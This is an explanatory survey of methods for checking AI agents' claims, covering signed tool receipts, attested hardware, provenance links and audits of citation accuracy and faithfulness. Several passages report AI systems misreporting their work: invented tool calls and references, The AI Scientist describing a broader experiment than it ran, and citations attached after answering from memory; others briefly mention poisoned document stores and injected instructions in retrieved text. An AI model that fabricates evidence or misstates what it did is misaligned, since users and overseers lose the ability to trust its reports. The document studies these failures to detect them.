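Many tool calls don't involve a public website. For these, Basu proposes a *receipt*, a signed record of what a tool was asked to do and what it returned. The scheme relies on the *runtime*, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. For the question about Alice's emails, the scheme works as follows.

1. The model asks for a search, and the runtime runs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt. It contains an identifier, the name of the tool, a hash of the search terms, a hash of the raw output, the number of results (3), a few facts extracted from the output, such as the sender and the subject line "Deadline update", and the time.
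3. The runtime signs the receipt with an HMAC, using a key that the model never sees.
4. The model gets the raw output and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to tag every factual claim in its answer by source.
5. A checking program compares each tagged claim with the receipt it cites.
6. The user gets the answer with a label, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The tags come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified knowledge by its source. The main ones call for different checks:

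| Source of the claim | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Alice sent 3 emails | The count and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The emails it rests on exist |
| Outside source | Reuters expects rates to rise | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | There are no emails from Alice | The search returned nothing |
| None | An opinion | Nothing; it flags the claim |

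The labels "verified" and "unverified" alone would not fit the remark that Alice seems worried. It may be a sensible inference, but no email states it.

Basu tested the scheme on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct. Basu inserted an error into each of the other 1,200, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and used each of six types of error 200 times.

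| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---:|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| False "nothing found" | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a source never opened | 78.4% |

The scheme also flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each answer. A classifier that used only features of the response caught 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct responses.

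The detection rate for invented tool calls is below 100%, even though looking up a missing receipt is mechanical, because the program must first identify what an answer claims. Models left out the tags in roughly 8% to 15% of answers, depending on the model, and Chinese numbers, which group digits by ten thousands, sometimes caused errors when the program compared counts.

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of their six rates, which is about 87%.

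The larger problem is that the test was artificial. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself, as Basu acknowledges, and two-thirds of the test responses contained errors. With that mix, about 98% of the scheme's warnings are correct (1,092 of 1,116, using the 91% figure). If only 1 response in 20 contained an error, about 54% of warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Claims labelled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, but that figure comes from the same mix.

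*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a related system, a checker that looks for sentences claiming a completed action and matches them against signed receipts. It wrongly flagged 10% of the honest answers in a fixed set of 250 test cases, but 38% (13 of 34) when two models wrote the answers themselves using live tools, some of which failed, refused the request or crashed. In this second test, it also caught 25 of the 26 answers that the receipts did not back. Seven of the 13 wrongly flagged answers were truthful reports of failure, such as "attempted X, but failed", and the other six involved tools whose names the checker did not recognise. The receipts still helped, since without them the same checker flagged 24 of the 34 honest answers.

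### Who holds the key

Basu's paper prints this formula for the signature:

signature = HMAC(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

The signature formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although the text around it states that any change to the count would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change a count of 3 to 5 without the key, and the signature would still be valid. The checking program compares the model's claims with exactly those two fields, so it would be relying on the altered count. Anyone who had kept the raw output could still catch the change, because the formula includes the output's hash. Adding the two fields to the formula would fix the problem. The omission does not affect the test results, because nobody in the test tampered with receipts.

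The choice of an HMAC is harder to fix. The company that runs the agent holds the key, so it can produce a valid receipt for a search that never happened. An outside auditor would need the key to check the receipts, and could then forge them too. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the receipts in Basu's scheme cannot defend against a compromised operator. The receipts protect a user from a model that makes things up, which is the more common worry with a personal assistant, but they aren't enough for a customer in a dispute with the operator.

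Maxwell's system uses public-key signatures, so outsiders can check a receipt without being able to make one. It keeps the private key in a separate process that the agent's code can't reach, but the operator still owns the key. Each log entry also includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit or reordering shows up.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving the request sign instead. In Alice's case, the mail provider would sign a receipt for the search, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Neither the agent nor its operator holds a signing key. Creating a receipt takes the service about half a millisecond of computation. The log records when each receipt arrived, so someone who steals a service's key cannot backdate forged receipts to before the theft.

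Figuera acknowledges that this approach leaves gaps. If an agent acts without calling a participating service, it produces no receipts, and the owner cannot tell it from an agent that did nothing. A service can collude with the operator. If a log holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

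### Proofs that a program ran correctly

*Attested hardware* can also limit the operator's power. The processor contains a private key that its manufacturer has certified. It computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs that hash together with a random number from the user, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The user compares the hash with that of a published program. If the runtime ran on such a processor and kept its signing key inside the protected program, the operator could not replace the runtime undetected with one that forges receipts. The user would instead have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical attack.

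Zero-knowledge proofs of inference aim for a similar assurance without special trust in a chip. Write a model's run as

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*)

where *x* is the input, *w* the model's internal parameters and *y* the output. The operator publishes a commitment to *w*, a value that fixes the parameters without revealing them, and then proves that *y* is what the model with those parameters produces from *x*. The cost is high. According to Basu, a 2024 system called zkLLM is thousands of times slower than simply running the model, and zkAgent, from 2026, needs minutes per query.

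Such a proof would expose an operator who secretly used a cheaper model or edited the output, but it would not show that the output is true. If the search for Alice's messages returns nothing and the model writes "you have 3 emails from Alice" anyway, the model has still run as built, *y* equals *f*(*w*, *x*), and the proof is valid. Whether the sentence is true depends on how *y* relates to the mailbox, which the equation does not cover. Attested hardware has the same limit.

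With some claims, a model can supply a proof of the claim itself. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether *N* = 474,397,531 is prime, and then pressed it for evidence. It gave the factorisation

*N* − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

and a number *a* = 46,305,020 with two properties. Dividing *a*^(*N*−1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing *a*^((*N*−1)/*q*) by *N* does not, for any of the prime factors *q* = 2, 3, 5 and 251. It follows that the powers of *a* run through *N* − 1 different remainders before they repeat. None of these shares a factor with *N*, so every number from 1 to *N* − 1 is free of common factors with *N*, which makes *N* prime. Anyone can check the arithmetic.

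No theorem determines how many messages Alice's mailbox holds, so the evidence has to come from the record.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A long research report may have hundreds of signed records behind it, and the reader may still be unable to tell which record belongs to which sentence. W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how something was produced in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as searches), and the people or programs responsible. It could record that an agent ran certain searches, read 30 papers and derived a report from them. Rasheed and colleagues argue that such a record helps someone repeat the work but does not show why any particular claim in the report is right.

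In one example, The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers, planned to test a method with several values of a setting. It later revised its code so that it effectively tested only one, but its paper still described the broader test. Every log entry from such a run could be complete and authentic. A reader would notice the discrepancy only by comparing the paper's description of the test with the run itself.

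The extension Rasheed and colleagues proposed in February 2026 treats each claim as an item in the record. Links connect the claim to the relevant evidence and show how that evidence bears on it, including where sources conflict. The agent builds and checks these links while writing, rather than after publication. Rasheed and colleagues also propose four measures for the result: provenance coverage (whether claims have links), provenance soundness (whether the links hold up), contradiction transparency (whether the report reveals conflicts) and audit effort (how much work checking takes).

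However, an agent that misreads a paper while creating the links will also link to it wrongly, and signing the network would only preserve the mistake. A signature can't show whether a passage supports a claim, so that needs a separate check.

### Genuine records of false things

A camera that signs its photos can sign a photo of a screen just as it would any other. Sony sells 3D technology that, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, can verify that the subject was a real object rather than a flat image on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud analysis looks for photos of screens. Other sensors can be tricked in similar ways. If someone warms a thermometer by hand or plays a recording to a microphone, the device will accurately measure and sign the staged input.

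Someone who wants assistants to repeat a falsehood can also publish it on a web page that is likely to come up when an agent searches for the relevant question. A TLSNotary proof would then correctly show that the site sent the page, even though the claim on it is false. Some fabricated material is already in places that researchers trust. Rasheed and colleagues cite evidence of AI-fabricated papers in Google Scholar.

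An organisation's own assistant may search a document store that has been poisoned with a false passage. A single document written to resemble a likely question can displace many genuine ones in the search results. A hash taken when the document arrived shows only that it has not changed since. Retrieved text can also contain instructions that the model may follow as if they came from its user.

An agent's long-term memory is a document store too, and the agent can poison it by saving its own mistakes. Maxwell's system accepts an entry only if it has a valid signature from an approved kind of source. In tests, it blocked all 50 attempts to save the model's own unverified statements and all 50 attempts with forged keys. The signature check only verifies an entry's source, so a false statement from an approved tool still gets in. Maxwell points out that a tool that falsely reports success will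 produce a false receipt with a valid signature.

The usual remedy is to check more sources, which helps more if they are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a web page would include it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One such page raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Three independent pages raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third pages copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1.

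Software can spot copies only if they look alike. Maxwell's system groups pages that share runs of words, so several reprints of one news report count as a single source. In one test, it merged all 45 sets of reprinted pages. In another, it merged every set when the copies differed in about 15% of their wording, and 40% of the sets when they differed in about 30%. It merged none at about 45%, when the copies had restructured clauses, and a language model can reword an article that thoroughly in seconds.

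Checking data against independent sources works best when the same trick would not corrupt all of them. A picture on a screen may pass for a real object on a second camera as easily as on the first, but it won't produce the right reading on a scale under the object. A second copy of a poisoned document store contains the same changes, while the original publisher's version may expose them. When sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Some events also leave only one record. If a single microphone recorded a consultation, the recording can be checked only against the memories of the people in the room.

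## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A document can be genuine and reach the model intact but still not back the sentence that cites it. A source *supports* a claim if, read fairly, it backs that claim. Researchers also call this citation correctness. Anyone who can open the source can check for support, and several teams have done so on a large scale since 2023.

### The "according to" test

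Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support by a test that takes no technical knowledge. Let *s* be a statement, *t* the time at which the system makes it, and *P* the passages the system cites. Then *P* supports *s* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

"According to *P*, *s*"

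with *s* understood as of time *t*.

In one example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age, because a reader can work it out from the two dates. If the system only wrote "he was 25 years old", the tester first has to establish who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The date of the answer can also matter. Harrison died in November 2001, so a source with that date supports "he died over 15 years ago" in an answer from 2021 but not in one from 2010.

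A cited source can support a claim that is false. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate assessment, so a system that accurately repeats a false web page passes the test for support. A true claim fails if its cited source is irrelevant. The test also does not establish that the model relied on the source when it wrote the sentence.

In some cases, a strict judge and a lenient one could reasonably disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system cites it for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, which the source states for only one of them.

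A citation can fail in three ways:

- The source does not exist.
- The source exists but is the wrong one, and backs no part of the claim.
- The source backs only part of the claim.

A program can detect most invented web addresses by trying to open them. Someone has to read the page to find out whether it fails to support the claim or supports only part of it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found both problems in one sentence, which credited the James Webb telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation. The sentence cited a NASA page and a CNN page, and both links worked and led to pages about the telescope. But the NASA page was about Webb confirming an exoplanet for the first time, not taking the first direct image of one, and the CNN page supported only the claim about the Pillars.

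### Precision and recall

Liu and colleagues score a whole answer with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of the answer's statements about the world that their citations, taken together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole statement but all of its citations together do.

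Take this short answer, with letters for the cited pages:

> Cycling improves heart health (A) and lowers cholesterol (B). It also strengthens the legs (A, C). Most people can take it up at any age.

Suppose that page A covers only heart health, page B only cholesterol and page C only leg strength.

| Sentence | Fully supported? | Citations that count | Citations in total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heart and cholesterol | Yes, by A and B together | 2 | 2 |
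| Legs | Yes, by C | 1 | 2 |
| Any age | No, it has no citation | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 3/4. If page B turns out to be about blood pressure, the first sentence is no longer supported. The citation of A no longer counts either, because A supports only half of that sentence and no other citation supports the rest. Recall then falls to 1/3 and precision to 1/4.

A system can easily raise either measure at the expense of the other. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision. Writing forty sentences with a single correct citation would give perfect precision but a recall of only 2.5%.

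In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which kept the citations accurate but added irrelevant text to the answers.

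By 2025, companies were also selling *deep research* systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine products of both types. Citation accuracy, a measure similar to precision, was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 31% for its ordinary web search. The other deep research modes scored between these two.

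The exact figures may be unreliable. Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. They also report that 58% of the citations from Perplexity's deep research mode were accurate, but that 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any of its listed sources. With about six citations per answer, both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements classed as irrelevant to the question.

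### Sources that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten commercial systems. They requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted a dead link as stale if they found an archived copy and as invented if they did not.

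Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research invented the largest share, 13.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the smallest, 3.0%. Deep research systems together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search, but Google's product supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's deep research invented only 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than any search model except Anthropic's two, so long reports do not inevitably have more invented sources.

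For four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link was invented. A system that retrieves pages should sometimes return one that has since disappeared, so these models may have been writing addresses from memory. The samples were small, at 300 to 400 links each. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but they also count a real page as invented if the archive never captured it, which pushes the rates up.

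Rates also differ by subject. In a second test, with newer models and 32 fields, 5.4% of links were dead in business and 11.4% in theology. In medicine, 17.4% of links were dead for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dead links are the easiest failure to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them replace bad links before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites block automated visitors or charge for access.

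A cited source can exist and still be irrelevant to the claim. *BizSage* (2026) describes an audit of research agents in which InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid citations came from unrelated fields. The paper presents a competing system, which had no invented references in the audit.

### Real sources that do not back the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations of 14 models in three stages: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. For each of the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts for only 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on this last test, at 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%.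 GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2 at 59%.

More searching made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic, so the models were still finding suitable sources but attaching the wrong facts to them. The scoring method may explain some of the low scores, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model cited the source only for the last sentence.

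The most detailed audit is in medicine. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave unsolved biomedical questions to three models with public parameters, which could use tools to search medical databases. Fewer than 1% of their 4,863 citations were to records that did not exist. Jeong compares this with a study of mathematical writing by AI in which about 54% of the references were invented. In Jeong's audit, a language model then checked the title and abstract of each real source against the claim it was cited for, and a second model from a different company repeated the check.

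| Model | Real citations | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, second judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 produced 72% of the citations, so the bottom row mostly reflects that model. A simple average of the three wrong-paper rates would be 30%, but GLM-5.1's rate is based on only 97 citations.

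One answer put the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine at about 91%, which was roughly right, and named the right trial. But the identifier it gave led to an eye study that never mentioned a vaccine. A reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the mistake, and one who read the study might have rejected a claim that was roughly true. Such mistakes are also common in material that developers use for testing. Jeong had a language model write reference answers to the questions, and about 74% of their citations did not support the claim.

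The newest models still overstate what their sources cover. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which Zyskind kept out of the search results. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as answering the question or coming very close. In 34 of those cases, the paper differed from the question in several important ways or was even further from it. For example, GPT-6 Sol said a question about predicting people's privacy choices had been substantially answered, but the study it cited tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

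The models could often detect these errors. When Zyskind had them check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of artificial questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. So at least some unsupported citations come from how models write answers rather than an inability to understand the source.

Even when summarizing a single document, models sometimes add claims it doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test of document summaries by the company Vectara. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while the rate for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was 5.6%. Newer models have apparently not improved consistently at this task, though they have improved greatly at many others.

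### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a note-taker combines the results, and a main writer assembles the report. A claim may pass through all of these agents, and any of them can change it or lose its citation.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three such systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, using a three-step procedure to compare each agent's sentences with what that agent had received.

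1. Find the passages in the agent's input that back the sentence. If they do not fully back it, the agent has fabricated something.
2. Set aside the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer back the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited material.
3. Compare the citations. If the sentence has none, or lacks some that it needs, the agent has dropped them.

Checking whether the cited source supports a claim separates an agent's own errors from those it inherited from the source. The rates below are shares of sampled sentences, except in the first row, which uses excerpts.

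| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searcher, copied excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Note-taker | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | – | 61.6% | – |
| Main writer | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher summarised all its search results together, while the searchers in the other two systems summarised each page separately. The systems also differed in their models. AI-Q used a small model for its notes and a much stronger one for the final report, while TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout.

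Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from the final report. They tested the main writer first, and if its sentence was sound given its input, they moved to the agent that had supplied the input. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors originated with the main writer, although the note-taker was wrong more than twice as often. This is partly because many bad notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing stops at the first error it finds. If the note-taker and the main writer both made a mistake, the error is attributed only to the main writer, so the figure does not mean that AI-Q's notes are harmless.

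The kind of error matters as much as its origin. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Fabrications made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and its main writer repeatedly attributed precise, invented statistics to real sources. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original sources.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the main writer the copied excerpts instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were around 4 points. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

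### News and the courts

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit of AI assistants' news answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

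The EBU (2025) found significant problems of some kind in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in more than half of answers, but the EBU cautions that the two studies' results are not directly comparable. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, although the assistants have changed since then.

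For law, Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database by Damien Charlotin that listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one case, eight of the nine citations produced by a firm's AI tool were fictitious, and the court sanctioned three lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without such trouble, so the database can't be used to calculate a rate. It probably also misses many cases in which lawyers cited a real judgment for something the court never decided, because opposing lawyers can spot an invented judgment much more easily.

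In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Looking up the case names would not be enough, since a filing can attribute a false quotation to a real case.

### Why the rates differ

The audits disagree so widely partly because they count different things.

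| Audit | What it counts | Partial support | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences and citations | Counts if the sources together suffice | People |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations | No separate category | GPT-5 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a sentence and a citation | Fails if a fact is missing | A language model |
| Jeong | Citations | A separate category | Two language models |
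| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Counts if the sources together suffice | GPT-5 mini |

The failure rate depends on whether an audit counts sentences or whole answers. Suppose that sources support 95% of an assistant's sentences and that errors are independent. A ten-sentence answer then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported sentence. The same assistant would have a failure rate of 5% in an audit of sentences and 40% in an audit of ten-sentence answers. The EBU's 45% is a rate per answer and includes problems other than sourcing, so it can't be compared with Jeong's 15.9%.

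How partial support is counted can matter even more. By the first judge's verdicts, 37.4% of the citations from Jeong's models fully supported the claim, and 84.1% supported it at least partly. The looser standard may be enough for a user who needs background reading, but someone about to rely on a dose or a date needs full support, because the unsupported part may be the dose or date itself.

Judges also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Jeong's second judge rated about 28% of citations as partially supported, which leaves about 61% with full support. The first judge's figure for full support was 37.4%. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise reported fewer wrong papers than the models did. Their agreement with the models was only 0.29 and 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study of multi-agent systems, the automatic verdict matched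 the human one for 76% of 50 sentences. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels.

Comparing systems within one audit is safer than comparing them across audits, because the same rules apply to every system. Jeong's two judges disagreed about how many papers were wrong, but both ranked DeepSeek-V4 best and GLM-5.1 worst.

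## Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Germany, and it retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The assistant answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The citation passes any test of whether the document supports the answer, but the model also learned the capital of Germany in training. It may have answered from memory and then cited a document that happened to agree, and the user would see the same text either way.

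In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce *citation faithfulness*, which means that the answer depended on the source it cites. Under their full definition, the model must have retrieved the document, and the document must support the claim and have causally influenced it. They use the term *post-rationalisation* for attaching a source to an answer that came from memory.

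A model can also use a source that does not support its claim, for instance by misreading it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes *contributive* attribution (finding the sources that caused a statement) from *corroborative* attribution (finding sources that support it). Published "faithfulness" scores often measure only corroborative attribution.

### Planting words in the wrong document

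Wallat and colleagues ran a three-step test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used 1,444 real questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each.

1. The model answers and marks the phrase that each citation covers. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
2. The researchers add that phrase to a passage that does not answer the question. In this case they used an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now broke off in mid-sentence with the words "Carl Weathers".
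3. They ask again and see whether the model cites the doctored passage for the same phrase. Here it cited the two original passages and the Nixon article.

The researchers discarded cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

| Passage they doctored | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Doctored passage cited | Share of reappearances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
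| Relevant but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited before for another phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But 57% is how often the model cited a doctored passage, so it is not an error rate for ordinary citations. As a share of all 702 tests, the figure would be 39%.

The experiment shows that the model often picks citations by matching words, but it doesn't establish where the answers came from. The model may have read the name Carl Weathers in the two original passages and then cited every passage that contained it, in which case only the third citation was unfaithful.

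The doctored passages might also have been more informative than intended. To check, the researchers gave the model only the doctored passage, and it still produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases. When given only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in about 30% to 40%. They had expected a rate near zero with the doctored passage and a higher rate with the cited ones. Most of the doctored passages evidently did not contain the claim, but a planted phrase can work as a hint.

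Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a stricter rule that every sentence must end with exactly one citation. The model could therefore cite the doctored passage only by dropping the original. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

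They also ran the same input without the planted words as a control, and the model essentially never cited the passage for that claim. With the words planted, the citation moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web text. These rates are far below 57%, probably in part because Command R+ could add a passage to its list without dropping another. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a moved citation may have an innocent explanation, since the words really were in the doctored passage and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages.

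Training a model to answer correctly did not make it cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original model, and the third did 3 percentage points worse on the web text. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The result is not surprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations.

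### Changing the source and asking again

A more direct test is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it has used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it has answered from memory. An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

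When dates were moved by 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (about 15 billion). Size is not the only factor, because the share was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than the largest Qwen2.5 model. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

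The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that ignores a date that is off by two centuries may be using its memory to reject an obvious mistake, which is often what a user would want. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the date from the passages, added the one it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The 13.3% figure counts these cases as use of the passages. Without them, 56 of 280 answers, or 20%, came from memory.

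Abbas and colleagues then ran an automatic support checker on the same answers, and it did no better than chance at identifying those that came from memory. They regard this as unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, but in this test they had removed the original date from every passage that contained it, so an answer that gave this date had no support in the passage it cited. A good checker should have noticed, so the failure reflects a weakness in this checker more than a limit of support checks in general.

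A more basic limit is that the test shows what a model does when its memory and the passages disagree. In the original run they agreed, and either might have been enough to produce the answer, so the test may not show which one the model used.

These models are small by current standards, and the evidence on larger ones is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest for answering scientific questions, reports that GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but that the details of its answers typically did not come from them. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar problem. The team based this on a low score for support and a manual review of the runs, without altering the documents. The team's own system declined to answer when the documents lacked the information, and some of the contest's measures penalised it for that.

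Lawyers need to know whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the authority, for example by asking about a violation of Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights (torture) instead of Article 8 (private life). The seven models named the right governing authority in 67% to 100% of answers when told to name it. Changing the authority changed their verdicts 30% to 77% of the time on two sets of court cases and 43% to 50% of the time on a set of contracts.

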